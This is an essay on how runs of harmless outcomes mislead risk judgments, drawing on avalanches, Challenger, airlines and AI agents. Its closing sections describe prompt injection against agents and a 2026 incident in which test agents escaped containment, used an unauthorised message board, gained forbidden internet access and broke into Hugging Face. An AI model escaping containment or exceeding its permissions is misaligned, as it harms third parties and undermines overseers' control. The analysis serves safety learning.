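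On this account, a skier could drift toward riskier slopes without revising her estimate of the danger. Status can have the same effect. Stephens describes a survey of 648 North Americans in which about a third cared how their skiing compared with other people's. If the boldest descents of last year become normal this year, someone who wants to stand out has to keep looking for steeper slopes. Harmless outcomes still play a part, because a serious accident would probably interrupt the process, but they need not drive it. McCammon's talk doesn't test this account against the alternatives, and the records so far aren't enough to do so.

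### What outsiders conclude from harmless records

Avalanche educators and forecasters judge a whole population of skiers by its record. In the United States, that record looks reassuring. McCammon and McNeil cite a conservative estimate that winter backcountry use grew eightfold from 1995, while annual deaths stayed about the same. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the risk of death per user fell to about an eighth of what it was. The Colorado Sun (2020) reported that researchers were surprised by the flat death toll. The death rate from ski touring also fell in Switzerland, from 11 a year per 100,000 participants in 1984–1993 to 4 in 2004–2013, according to Swissinfo.

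People are now more likely to survive an avalanche, so a lower death rate doesn't show that they choose safer slopes than they used to. In the American accidents that McCammon and McNeil studied, avalanche beacons first appeared in 1979 and are now present in about 80% of cases, and companions make fewer mistakes during rescues. Kurt Winkler, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Less snow, or more risk?*, gives faster rescue and better forecasts as important reasons for the Swiss decline. If rescue alone had halved the number of deaths per avalanche, skiers could have triggered twice as many avalanches per day without raising the death rate.

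McCammon and McNeil found no fatal accident in the files in which the party had followed all the standard safety advice without error, and they take this as support for the view that the advice saves lives. That may well be true, but the finding is weak evidence for it, because if hardly anyone follows all of the advice without error on an ordinary day, hardly any victims will have done so either.

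Skiers act a little like overseers when they look at other people's tracks. In the Italian experiment, people were more willing to ski an imaginary slope if it already had tracks on it. In the American one, they were more willing if it had none, perhaps because they were thinking about fresh powder. So it isn't clear how far skiers treat tracks as proof of safety. Tracks do provide some evidence about safety, and McCammon accepts that heavy traffic may stabilise a slope to some degree. But he points out that at least 63% of the accidents he studied happened in well-travelled areas, so such areas are not always safe. To tell whether they are safer than other areas, he would have needed to know what share of all trips went there.

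## Studies of experts who work under lethal risk

Mountain guides, avalanche forecasters and ski patrollers spend far more days in avalanche terrain than most recreational skiers do. This experience may teach them to recognise danger that a recreational skier would miss. But thousands of harmless days may also make them more confident than those days justify.

### When intuition deserves trust

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, tried to settle when an expert's intuition is reliable. Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two requirements. The setting must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice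 with quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in intensive care for newborns come close to meeting both requirements, reliable cues and prompt feedback. Some can recognise an infection before the blood test confirms it, and they soon find out whether they were right. People who pick stocks fail the first requirement because no cue available to them predicts prices well enough. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert may be skilled at only some parts of a job, and that feeling confident about a judgement doesn't prove it is right.

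Avalanche work partly meets the first requirement. Fresh wind-blown snow and recent avalanches are signs of danger every winter. The cues behind the danger forecast are clearly informative too, since risk in the Swiss GPS study rose steeply with the forecast level. But an unseen thin spot in the slab can determine whether a single crossing triggers an avalanche. An expert can therefore learn to recognise a dangerous day or kind of slope much better than they can learn to predict the outcome of one descent.

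Whether the second requirement is met depends on the job. A ski patroller who throws explosives onto a slope finds out within seconds whether it slides. A guide gets much poorer feedback. When she skis a slope she judged safe, almost always nothing happens, whether or not she was right. She also rarely finds out whether a slope she avoided as dangerous would have slid.

Deaths are too rare to show an individual ski guide that their decisions are dangerous. Stewart-Patterson (2013), in *The Role of Intuition in the Decision Process of Expert Ski Guides*, puts the average in Canadian mechanised skiing, where helicopters or snowcats carry people uphill, at just under 1.5 deaths per 100,000 skier days. Suppose a guide leads ten guests on 100 days a winter for 20 winters. At that rate, the guide should expect about 0.3 deaths among the guests over those 20,000 guest days, and has at least a 74%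 chance of a career without any. A guide who is three times as dangerous still has at least a 40% chance. These are minimums because one avalanche can kill several people, so the same number of deaths can come from fewer accidents. If a guide was equally likely to be either kind, 20 winters without a death should raise the chance that they are the safer kind from 50% to about 65% at most.

### Does guiding lower the risk?

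The Canadian rate is nearly 15 deaths per million skier days, compared with roughly ten for ski touring. Comparing days may hide a benefit of professional guidance, because a helicopter can take people to the top of a slope many times a day, while ski tourers have to climb. If a helicopter skier makes ten descents a day and a tourer makes two, the risk per descent is about 1.5 per million for the helicopter skier and 5 per million for the tourer.

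Those descent counts are only illustrative, and the two groups ski different slopes in different snow. The two death rates may also include different causes of death, since people die in the mountains from falls or from suffocating in deep snow as well. To isolate the guides' effect, a researcher would have to compare guided and unguided parties on similar slopes in similar conditions, and count their descents.

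GPS tracks could show whether guides move to gentler slopes when the danger rises, but not whether they move far enough, for the same reason that a day without an accident can't show this.

### What professionals say they rely on

*Avalanche Experts' Judgment and Decision Making* (Adams, 2005) draws on a survey and two focus groups with 37 Canadian avalanche professionals, about 12% of the professional members of the Canadian Avalanche Association. They included ski guides, highway technicians and park wardens, and 45% had worked in the field for at least twenty years. Adams asked them about the most significant avalanche decision of their careers, using a method from Klein's line of research in which experts recount one real decision in detail.

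The experts described using intuition in 95% of the accounts, and in 83% of those it was their main way of deciding. Adams defines intuition as recognising a familiar pattern from a few cues, often before being able to explain it. The experts used it most in the field, when time was short, and mainly used analysis at morning meetings in the office, where they had more time and data. Many used one to check the other. For instance, a ski-area forecaster would ask "how do I feel about it?" at the end of the morning's analysis.

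Experts who rarely see an accident can learn from other sources. The professionals in Adams's study valued work in different regions and snow climates, formal training, and records of snow and weather, and they wanted to know what neighbouring operations had seen. Three-quarters of them also described imagining the outcome of a decision, including what would happen if the slope avalanched. They can't learn how likely an avalanche is this way, but imagining one makes its consequences harder to overlook when every recent outcome has been harmless.

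In several accounts, intuition worked as a warning. One expert described a "niggling doubt" that prompted a search for more information. If such a warning is mistaken, the expert loses a little time or misses a good run. The opposite intuition, that a slope feels safe, is much more dangerous when it is wrong, and a series of outings without harm would probably strengthen it.

One forecaster preparing a slope for an international extreme-skiing event was worried about a weakness deep in the snow. He used explosives extensively, but nothing slid. Helicopter skiing in the next area was not setting off avalanches either, and the local guides seemed to him unaware of the problem. By the next morning, one of the slopes had released in a slab 250 centimetres deep, and he called off the event. Several weeks later, the region's helicopter-skiing companies ended their season early because of the snow.

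If the forecaster had treated the explosives and the neighbours' descents as enough evidence, he would have had good reason to go ahead. He kept his doubts because he knew about the weak layer, which the harmless outcomes had not removed. The local guides may have learned the wrong lesson from those outcomes, but only the forecaster's account is on record.

The forecaster also said that he was "paid to say NO", and that a refusal had never been the wrong decision. But a refusal can rarely be proved wrong, so an overcautious expert can go uncorrected for as long as an overconfident one.

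These accounts show how experts explain their decisions, which may differ from how they made them. Adams asked about the most significant decisions, so the accounts include little about ordinary days, when complacency would be most likely to develop. She also did not compare the experts' judgments with an independent measure of the danger, so her figure of 95% is evidence that experts use intuition but does not measure how often it is correct.

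Stewart-Patterson's study does include ordinary days. Over the winters of 2008/09 and 2009/10, 35 helicopter and snowcat guides in British Columbia contributed 62 reports of good days and 34 of near misses, and he interviewed guides about their decisions. He found that intuition influenced most decisions, even though the guides had plenty of snow and weather data. His explanation of how intuition can go wrong is close to Hogarth's idea of a wicked learning environment: "When nothing bad happens, poor decisions can masquerade as good ones." A guide may then remember the poor decision as a pattern to repeat.

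Stewart-Patterson says this may happen, but his data don't establish how often. The guides were volunteers who chose which reports to send in, so 34 out of 96 isn't a rate. They could report only the near misses they noticed, so some of the 62 good days may have been near misses too.

A more direct test would have guides write down the chance that a slope will release just before patrollers blast it with explosives. After several hundred blasts, a researcher could compare the estimates with the results. Guides with twenty years' experience should underestimate the chance more than guides with five if long practice breeds overconfidence, and should estimate it more accurately if long practice corrects the error.

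### Learning without accidents

Professionals have several substitutes for the feedback that accidents would provide, and snow tests are the most direct. Adams cites research by Alec van Herwijnen and Bruce Jamieson on how the test block breaks. If the crack crosses the whole block suddenly and the snow above it slides off easily, nearby slopes may release in a similar way. A test gives information before anyone is exposed, but it samples only one spot, and most of its warnings look like false alarms, as Ebert's careful skier found.

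Forecasters also learn from avalanches that start by themselves. One forecaster in Adams's study noticed that some north-facing slopes had not yet released in conditions where he expected them to. He took this to mean that the snow was still up there, whereas someone who counted only outcomes would have thought the slopes were safe. He persuaded another group not to tour there, and later that morning a massive avalanche came down exactly where they had planned to be. He therefore learned, unusually, that a warning people had followed was right.

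Guides can learn of more of these events by sharing what they observe. The Canadian record that Ebert cites has about one avalanche per 580 ski runs. At that rate, a guide who skis ten runs a day would see one about every two months. If thirty such guides pooled their reports, they would hear of one roughly every two days. Canadian companies exchange observations daily for this reason. Sharing helps less if the guides all ski the same kinds of slope, or if their reports leave out embarrassing events.

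Many Canadian helicopter-skiing companies also hold a morning meeting at which the guides agree which runs to close for the day. A guide who later stands at the top of a closed run, with eager guests and no sign of danger, doesn't have to decide again. This makes guides less likely to be swayed by recent harmless outcomes, but only if they are free to disagree at the meeting and do not all rely on the same mistaken impression.

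All these substitutes depend on someone knowing which slope to assess. If a guide doesn't realise that a party is below a slope that can slide, a good snow test or a long list of closed runs helps little.

### The avalanche near Castle Peak

On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak, in California's Sierra Nevada, killed six clients and three guides from Blackbird Mountain Guides. Their group of eleven clients and four guides was leaving the Frog Lake huts at the end of a three-day trip. According to the company's *Statements and Reports* (2026), all four guides had training or certification from the American Mountain Guides Association, and each was qualified to teach avalanche courses.

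The danger that morning was obvious. SnowBrains' *Official Report on the Castle Peak, CA, Avalanche That Killed 9* quotes the investigation by the Sierra Avalanche Center, the regional forecasting office. Forty inches of settled storm snow had accumulated since 15 February on top of a weak layer in the older snow. At a ridgetop weather station 20 miles away, the wind averaged 75.6 miles per hour in the hour before the avalanche. That morning the center had raised its avalanche danger rating from considerable to high and recommended avoiding avalanche terrain and the ground below it.

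The guides had made some changes because of the storm. The day before, they had led the clients through trees to a 25-degree slope, where the skiing was excellent and there was no sign of avalanches. On the morning of the accident, they cancelled a planned run and told the clients to leave at once. They avoided Frog Lake Notch, the steep gully they had arrived through, and went around the back of Perry's Peak. Two surviving clients gave this account in *‘Avalanche!’*, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted from *The New York Times*.

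The two clients also said that on the climb from the huts, the guides stopped at steeper slopes and sent people across one at a time, so that a slide could catch only one of them. After descending the far side of the ridge, the party started up a gentle valley and bunched together behind the guides who were breaking trail. The avalanche came down from above and caught thirteen people. The last client and the fourth guide, who had fallen behind because of a faulty binding, escaped.

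In April, the company commissioned a report from Don Sharaf, an avalanche professional with 35 years of experience, and released the preliminary version in August. Sharaf examined weather data, guide records, GPS tracks, interviews and statements. He found that the party was on ground of only 10 or 11 degrees, far too gentle to slide by itself. The GPS data suggest that the party tried two or three times to cross a creek to terrain farther from the slopes above. Open water and vertical banks probably stopped them. KALW's *Report sheds more light on California's deadliest-ever avalanche* (2026) adds that the creek would normally have been frozen over, and that the avalanche buried the group 50 feet short of its planned route.

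Sharaf thinks the most likely reason for the lack of spacing is that the guides did not recognise that they were in an avalanche path. In passages quoted by Gegan (2026) in *New Report Sheds Light on Leadup to Castle Peak Avalanche*, he gives several reasons they may have missed this: the trees stood close together, more trees hid the slope where the avalanche began, the ground looked like what the party had just crossed, and a digital map on a phone can be impossible to use in a blizzard. He thinks nobody will ever know whether the party triggered the avalanche or it released naturally.

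In August, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, cited the company for seven alleged violations and proposed $151,300 in penalties. The largest was for failing to keep guides out of avalanche terrain when the danger was high. According to KUNR's *Cal/OSHA fines Blackbird Mountain Guides more than $150,000 over deadly avalanche* (2026), the agency also found that the company had no effective procedure for when the danger rating rose, had not assessed the risk of combining two groups, and had not checked that guides completed their morning hazard forms. ABC News' *Backcountry guide company faces $150K in fines after state's deadliest avalanche* (2026) reported on 21 August that the company had appealed, saying it had met every requirement, and that reviews for possible criminal charges were still open. The company had closed by November, according to Quarnstrom's *Backcountry Guide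 Company Behind Tahoe Avalanche Tragedy Closes Business* (2026).

### Misperception or confidence

The guides' actions that morning don't fit well with sparse catastrophic feedback as an explanation for the accident, at least for the bunching. According to that explanation, experienced guides stopped taking the danger seriously because they had made many trips in stormy weather and nothing terrible had happened.

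The guides spaced the party out on the steeper slopes, gave up the planned run and avoided the notch. The company's own forecast that morning rated the danger high at all elevations and called for a "MAJOR Step Back". If harmless trips had convinced the guides that the snow would hold, they should have been careless on the steeper slopes too, since they were in the same storm with the same clients. They most likely let people bunch up on the other slope because they failed to see the danger there.

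The site would have been hard to recognise as dangerous even in good weather. Jack Dolan of the *Los Angeles Times* went there a month later with a guide, who said it was "not the spot I would have been most worried about". Dolan's article, *Retracing the fateful journey of the Tahoe avalanche victims*, explains that full-grown trees are usually a good sign, because saplings struggle to survive where avalanches are frequent. Here the trees were misleading, and the storm hid other cues, such as the steep slope above. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the immediate problem was the cues, and better feedback from earlier trips might not have helped guides who couldn't see where they were.

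The guides may instead have recognised some danger but kept the party together so as not to lose anyone in the poor visibility. Dale Atkins, an avalanche expert quoted in iNFOnews' *Analysis by avalanche experts questions decisions by guides*, thinks that staying together made sense on safer ground in such weather. Like Sharaf, he suspects that the guides did not realise they were in an avalanche path. But the attempts to cross the creek suggest that the guides knew there were avalanche slopes somewhere above and wanted more distance from them. They may still have believed that they were beyond the reach of a slide, or not known exactly where they were.

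Overconfidence more plausibly explains the earlier decisions to make the trip and to leave the huts by that route. Jim Hamilton, one of the surviving clients, told Dolan that if he had to name one cause it would be overconfidence, because the guides were "so used to going in and out of there". He recalled the lead guide describing an earlier storm so heavy that the guide had to dig down to the door of a hut. A client on a previous Frog Lake trip had given the company five stars for a fun, safe tour despite "significant avalanche conditions", and had praised at least one of the guides who later died. If guides learn partly from their clients' reactions, a review like that rewards the decision to go out in a storm because the trip ended well.

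Hamilton's opinion deserves some weight because he was there, but he didn't attend the guides' meetings, and he was explaining a disaster after the fact. The guides also had other reasons to leave. The storm was getting worse, the clients' cars were at the trailhead, and staying could have meant several more days in the huts. A safer-looking way down would have left the party miles from the cars. According to Sharaf, the guides avoided another route because it crossed private land whose owners had pursued trespassers. A person can accept a risk for reasons like these without believing it is small.

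Overconfidence can also lead to misperception. A guide who has come through a valley many times may check the map less often and fail to notice that the party has drifted under a slope. Another Sierra guide told Dolan that he would have taken the route, but with his head "buried in my phone the whole time". Sharaf explains what the guides failed to recognise, but leaves open whether past trips had made them check less carefully.

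There is also little testimony about what the guides believed about the slope above them. Three of the four guides are dead, and two of the six survivors declined to speak for Sharaf's report, as GearJunkie notes. The Sierra Avalanche Center relied heavily on the accounts of two clients near the back of the line, who had no part in choosing the route. Even if all of Cal/OSHA's citations survive the appeal, they will establish what the company should have done, but not what the guides believed.

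Other evidence could help distinguish between the explanations. The surviving guide may know whether anyone mentioned the slope before the avalanche. Data from the guides' phones might show whether they opened a map in the valley, and what location it displayed. The morning's hazard forms, if the guides filled them in, might list the slopes that worried them. A form that marked the north side of Perry's Peak as dangerous would weaken the case for misperception, though the guides could still have misjudged their position in the storm.

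Investigators would need records from before the accident to test whether harmless trips had made the guides more confident. GPS tracks and hazard forms from several winters could show how often these guides travelled when the danger was high, how close they came to known avalanche paths, and whether they spaced people out underneath them. If they kept their distance in the early years but moved closer after each uneventful season, on days of similar danger, that would be evidence of drift. If they had always spaced people out below Perry's Peak when they could see it, the bunching on 17 February would look much more like a failure to recognise where they were.

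## How organisations read violations that did no harm

An organisation writes down things that a guide would keep in their head. Its inspection reports and minutes can show what people believed before an accident, so outsiders don't have to rely on survivors' memories. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

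The sociologist Diane Vaughan used those records in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to trace what she called *normalization of deviance*, the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards because they have done no harm.

### Challenger's O-rings

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, the second as a backup. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach either ring.

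On the second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, blamed holes in the putty that shielded the ring and changed how they applied it. These joints were undamaged on the next several flights, so the repair seemed to have worked.

The erosion returned on the tenth flight, in February 1984. This time the engineers calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring's rubber, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed. NASA therefore decided that erosion was no reason to hold up a launch, which changed the standard from no erosion to a tolerable amount of it.

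In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch up to then, inspectors found that soot had blown past the primary O-ring in two booster joints and that heat had reached a backup ring. Thiokol told NASA that the next flight might show the same damage, which it called "not desirable" but acceptable. After a flight that April, inspectors found that a primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and that its backup had eroded too. This primary ring was in a different kind of joint, near the nozzle, and the engineers concluded that it had never sealed properly and that a stronger pressure test would have caught the fault. A NASA manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

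Vaughan repeatedly found the same sequence: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. When the shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent for the next one. NASA's rules required engineers to review each anomaly and justify flying with it. They did so, and in Vaughan's account nobody knowingly gambled with lives.

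The successful flights were weak evidence of safety. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster, which puts an upper bound of about 12% on the risk per flight, but NASA managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000. The engineers also had calculations and tests, but a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident objected that the joint was not designed to erode. The erosion showed that nobody fully understood how the joint was behaving, so the depth of past damage was a poor guide to the depth of future damage.

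The evening before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Managers at Marshall challenged them, partly because rings had also been damaged on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the launch went ahead at 31°F.

The seven earlier flights with damage to the joints between segments had taken off at anything from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious trend. The trend appears only when the undamaged flights are included. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. All four launches below 65°F had produced damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

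(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.4%.

In *‘Challenger’*, the statistician W. H. Cherry uses the shuttle disaster to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. Cherry draws on a 1989 analysis by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who estimated the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F as at least 13%. Avalanche accident files are incomplete in the same way, because they leave out uneventful trips.

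### Success and shrinking margins

Vaughan describes how NASA came to tolerate a fault. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken's *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988) describes a broader tendency for success to encourage people to cut safety margins. Engineers build in extra safety because they are unsure what a machine can take. When the machine keeps working, some of that extra looks like waste, and managers under pressure to save money or fly more often keep trimming it until something breaks. NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*. Four flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of more than 50% per flight.

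When operators cut safety margins after a run of successes, a clean record can understate the current risk, because the earlier successes came with wider margins. For example, if a rocket starts with a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster per flight, and its operators cut margins enough to double that risk after every ten successful flights, they have a 73% chance of completing fifty flights without a disaster. By then the risk is 32 in 1,000 per flight, and there is a 28% chance of a disaster in the next ten flights.

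Still, dropping precautions is often right. An airline that kept every precaution from its first year of flying would be very expensive and perhaps no safer. The decision should rest on knowing why a precaution is unnecessary, not only on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far.

The main objection to stories like Challenger's, which Starbuck and Milliken raised themselves, is that hindsight makes an accident look far more predictable than it was. Everyone looked at the O-rings after the accident, but before it managers had a huge number of possible failures to worry about. The shuttle Discovery had 1,232 parts that could each end a mission by breaking, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article. If NASA had accepted a hundred recurring anomalies and only one was lethal, grounding the fleet for each would have produced 99 false alarms. Vaughan similarly argues that the signals looked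 mixed to the people involved, because undamaged flights followed damaged ones, and that after a while they looked routine.

The objection doesn't entirely excuse the decision. The rings were among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, the damage had exceeded its predicted maximum, and Thiokol's engineers had asked for a delay. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam had broken off the fuel tank on many earlier flights, makes it less likely that Challenger was a fluke at NASA. But neither case can show how often organisations accept anomalies that turn out to be harmless, since people study both so closely only because they ended in disaster.

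### Which near misses airlines learned from

Airlines suit a statistical test better because there are many of them and they report incidents as well as accidents. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Dillon and Tinsley had also run the laboratory experiments in which people often treated near misses as successes. The airline study used Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events. It included fixed effects to account for lasting differences between carriers, so that an airline that was always safer than the rest wouldn't distort the result.

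Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports, for example, that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, both of which had caused accidents before, but took less notice when an aircraft rolled on a runway when it should have been standing still.

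Madsen and colleagues see the second group, the events that airlines ignored, as a missed opportunity, but ignoring them may partly be sensible triage. Madsen told KUER's *BYU, GU Research* (2016) that studies have found crews make at least one potentially hazardous mistake on 68% of commercial flights. No airline could investigate every one in depth, and a record of past accidents is a reasonable way to choose among them. If the ignored events really were benign, studying them would have prevented few accidents, and the statistics would look much the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the ignored events later contributed to accidents.

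Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes Southwest Flight 1455, which ran off a short runway at Burbank, California, in March 2000, smashed through a metal blast fence and stopped near a petrol station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which Madsen and colleagues cite as a clear example of normalization of deviance because the risky approach had worked before. The accident shows that the approach could fail at Burbank, but we cannot tell how misleading the earlier successes were without a count of them.

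Another study in the Georgetown article does provide the denominators. For a month, surveillance equipment at four airports recorded how often aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, and no aircraft collided on a taxiway during that time.

| Airport | Interactions between aircraft | Within three seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
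| New York (Kennedy) | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |

By raw count, Atlanta looks the most dangerous and Memphis the safest. Per interaction, Memphis has the highest rate, almost four times Atlanta's, and chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference. (The article states that near collisions were 31% more frequent in Atlanta than in Minneapolis, but its own figures make them 11% less frequent, a difference too small to mean anything.)

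None of the four airports had a collision, so the near misses add information that a collision count would not. Madsen and colleagues ask whether a high near-miss figure means that an airport is more dangerous or that its staff are better at handling aircraft close together. The question can't be settled from these figures, because they show how often aircraft came close but not why they didn't collide.

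### AI agents that nobody has attacked yet

Companies increasingly let AI agents read e-mail, run code or make purchases. In an attack called *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or message that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. In a 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies are coming to treat this risk as normal. They know that a language model won't always follow its instructions, but they let its output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they gradually become less careful or drop human checks. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger says that organisations mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for strong security.

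This record can mislead even more than the shuttle's did, because an agent is tested only when somebody attacks it. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks without harm, but only twenty of them involve a serious attack. By the rule of three, the million tasks would put the risk per task below 3 in a million. But the twenty failed attacks show only that an attack's chance of success is below about 14%. The million tasks are therefore a poor guide to the risk if attackers became more numerous or more skilled, and attackers have more reason to try once agents handle more money and data.

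Rehberger's warning about the evidence is therefore sound, but his account of how companies behave is harder to check. A company might drop human approval because earlier tasks went well, but also because approval is slow, because competitors have dropped it, or because a new model really is harder to fool. Telling these reasons apart would require dated records of what permissions a company gave its agents and why.

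### The signals before OpenAI's breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There had been signals before the incident, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called a "warning shot".

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents using the board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team made repairs, and the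 tests resumed.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) dates the break-in to 11 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after another internal alert.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The company's own summary, published the same day, uses "should have", which is a stronger admission because it implies that staff had enough information to act, not just that a better response was possible.

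On the surface, this looks like normalization of deviance. Agents crossed a limit, nobody outside the company appeared to suffer, and the tests went on. The events of 5 July fit particularly well, because the outage was a visible harm and got a formal response, while the message board, which had done no obvious harm by itself, did not lead to a wider investigation.

But the company's explanation for July is that information was split between teams, so the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. People can't judge a signal harmless if they have never heard of it. Vaughan described the same problem at NASA as *structural secrecy*, in which an organisation's divisions and reporting lines keep people from seeing all the relevant information. It can occur alongside normalization of deviance, but it needs a different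 remedy.

There is also evidence of release pressure. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees told executives months before the breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously (杨, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 2026). The exchange helps explain why monitoring was weak, but it isn't evidence of what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June.

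That decision matters most for the diagnosis because somebody looked at the signal that day and let the evaluation continue. They may have reasoned that agents had used the board before without harm. They may also have been busy with other alerts, lacked the authority to stop a test, or taken the activity for an ordinary security bug. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The outside investigators, Jackson and Ford, report that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late May signal.

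The public record establishes that OpenAI missed signals, but not that it discounted them because they had been harmless. NASA documented its reasons for accepting erosion, and researchers could trace how the accepted limit widened over several years. For OpenAI, the public record contains three signals in about six weeks and no comparable series of written decisions. Notes from 27 June that mentioned earlier harmless activity would make the case for normalization of deviance much stronger. If they showed a long queue of alerts and one tired engineer, workload would be the better explanation.

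OpenAI has since changed its rules, which would help with several of these causes. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch it fell, in effect, on the engineers who wanted to wait. The new rule will also cause unnecessary pauses, and if nearly all the pauses turn out to be for false alarms, staff may be tempted to relax it.

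### Small failures before large ones

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach, and that OpenAI hadn't put adequate protections in place. A company can neglect a precaution from the start because it is in a hurry or because nobody is responsible for it, without having learned a false lesson from harmless outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

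They also see some reason for optimism. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. If AI failures usually get worse gradually, companies will get plenty of painful but survivable lessons before a catastrophe. That would be much better feedback than a skier gets, who may have no warning before a fatal avalanche.

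The breach partly supports this view, because it led OpenAI to pause some training and tighten its controls, whereas the three earlier signals had not. But this means the company made its largest changes only after its agents had harmed somebody else. Small failures also don't always come to light by themselves. According to Matias and Zhang (2026) in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, other AI developers found similar incidents after the breach that they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

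David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company's reliance on learning from problems as they appear. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. Robinson and the two more optimistic writers could agree that small failures teach useful lessons. They disagree about whether the failures will stay small, and a few months of incidents can't settle that.

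### What a near-miss report would have to record

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others can report aviation incidents that fall short of accidents. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. AI has no reporting system as established, and Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act requires reports from developers of the largest models, which it defines partly by the computing power used in training. Matias and Zhang would judge risk more by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and would collect reports from everyone involved in deploying it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face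 incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Companies that investigate only the most serious incidents may repeat the airlines' pattern of learning mainly from dangers they already recognise. A log should therefore include near-violations that seem trivial, and somebody should examine a random sample of them. Each entry would have to state which limit the agent crossed, as it was worded beforehand. Otherwise, if a limit has shifted unnoticed, the log will no longer show violations of the original one.

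The log also needs to include the number of runs, so that a company can compare violation rates instead of counts. It would also have to record changes in the company's monitoring, since a better monitor finds more violations even when the agents behave the same.

A report should explain why no harm followed. A safeguard may have stopped the agent, the agent may have stopped by itself, or nothing valuable may have been within its reach. In the last case the company was lucky, and the same act could do serious damage elsewhere. The airport figures lack this information, so we can't use them to distinguish skill from luck.

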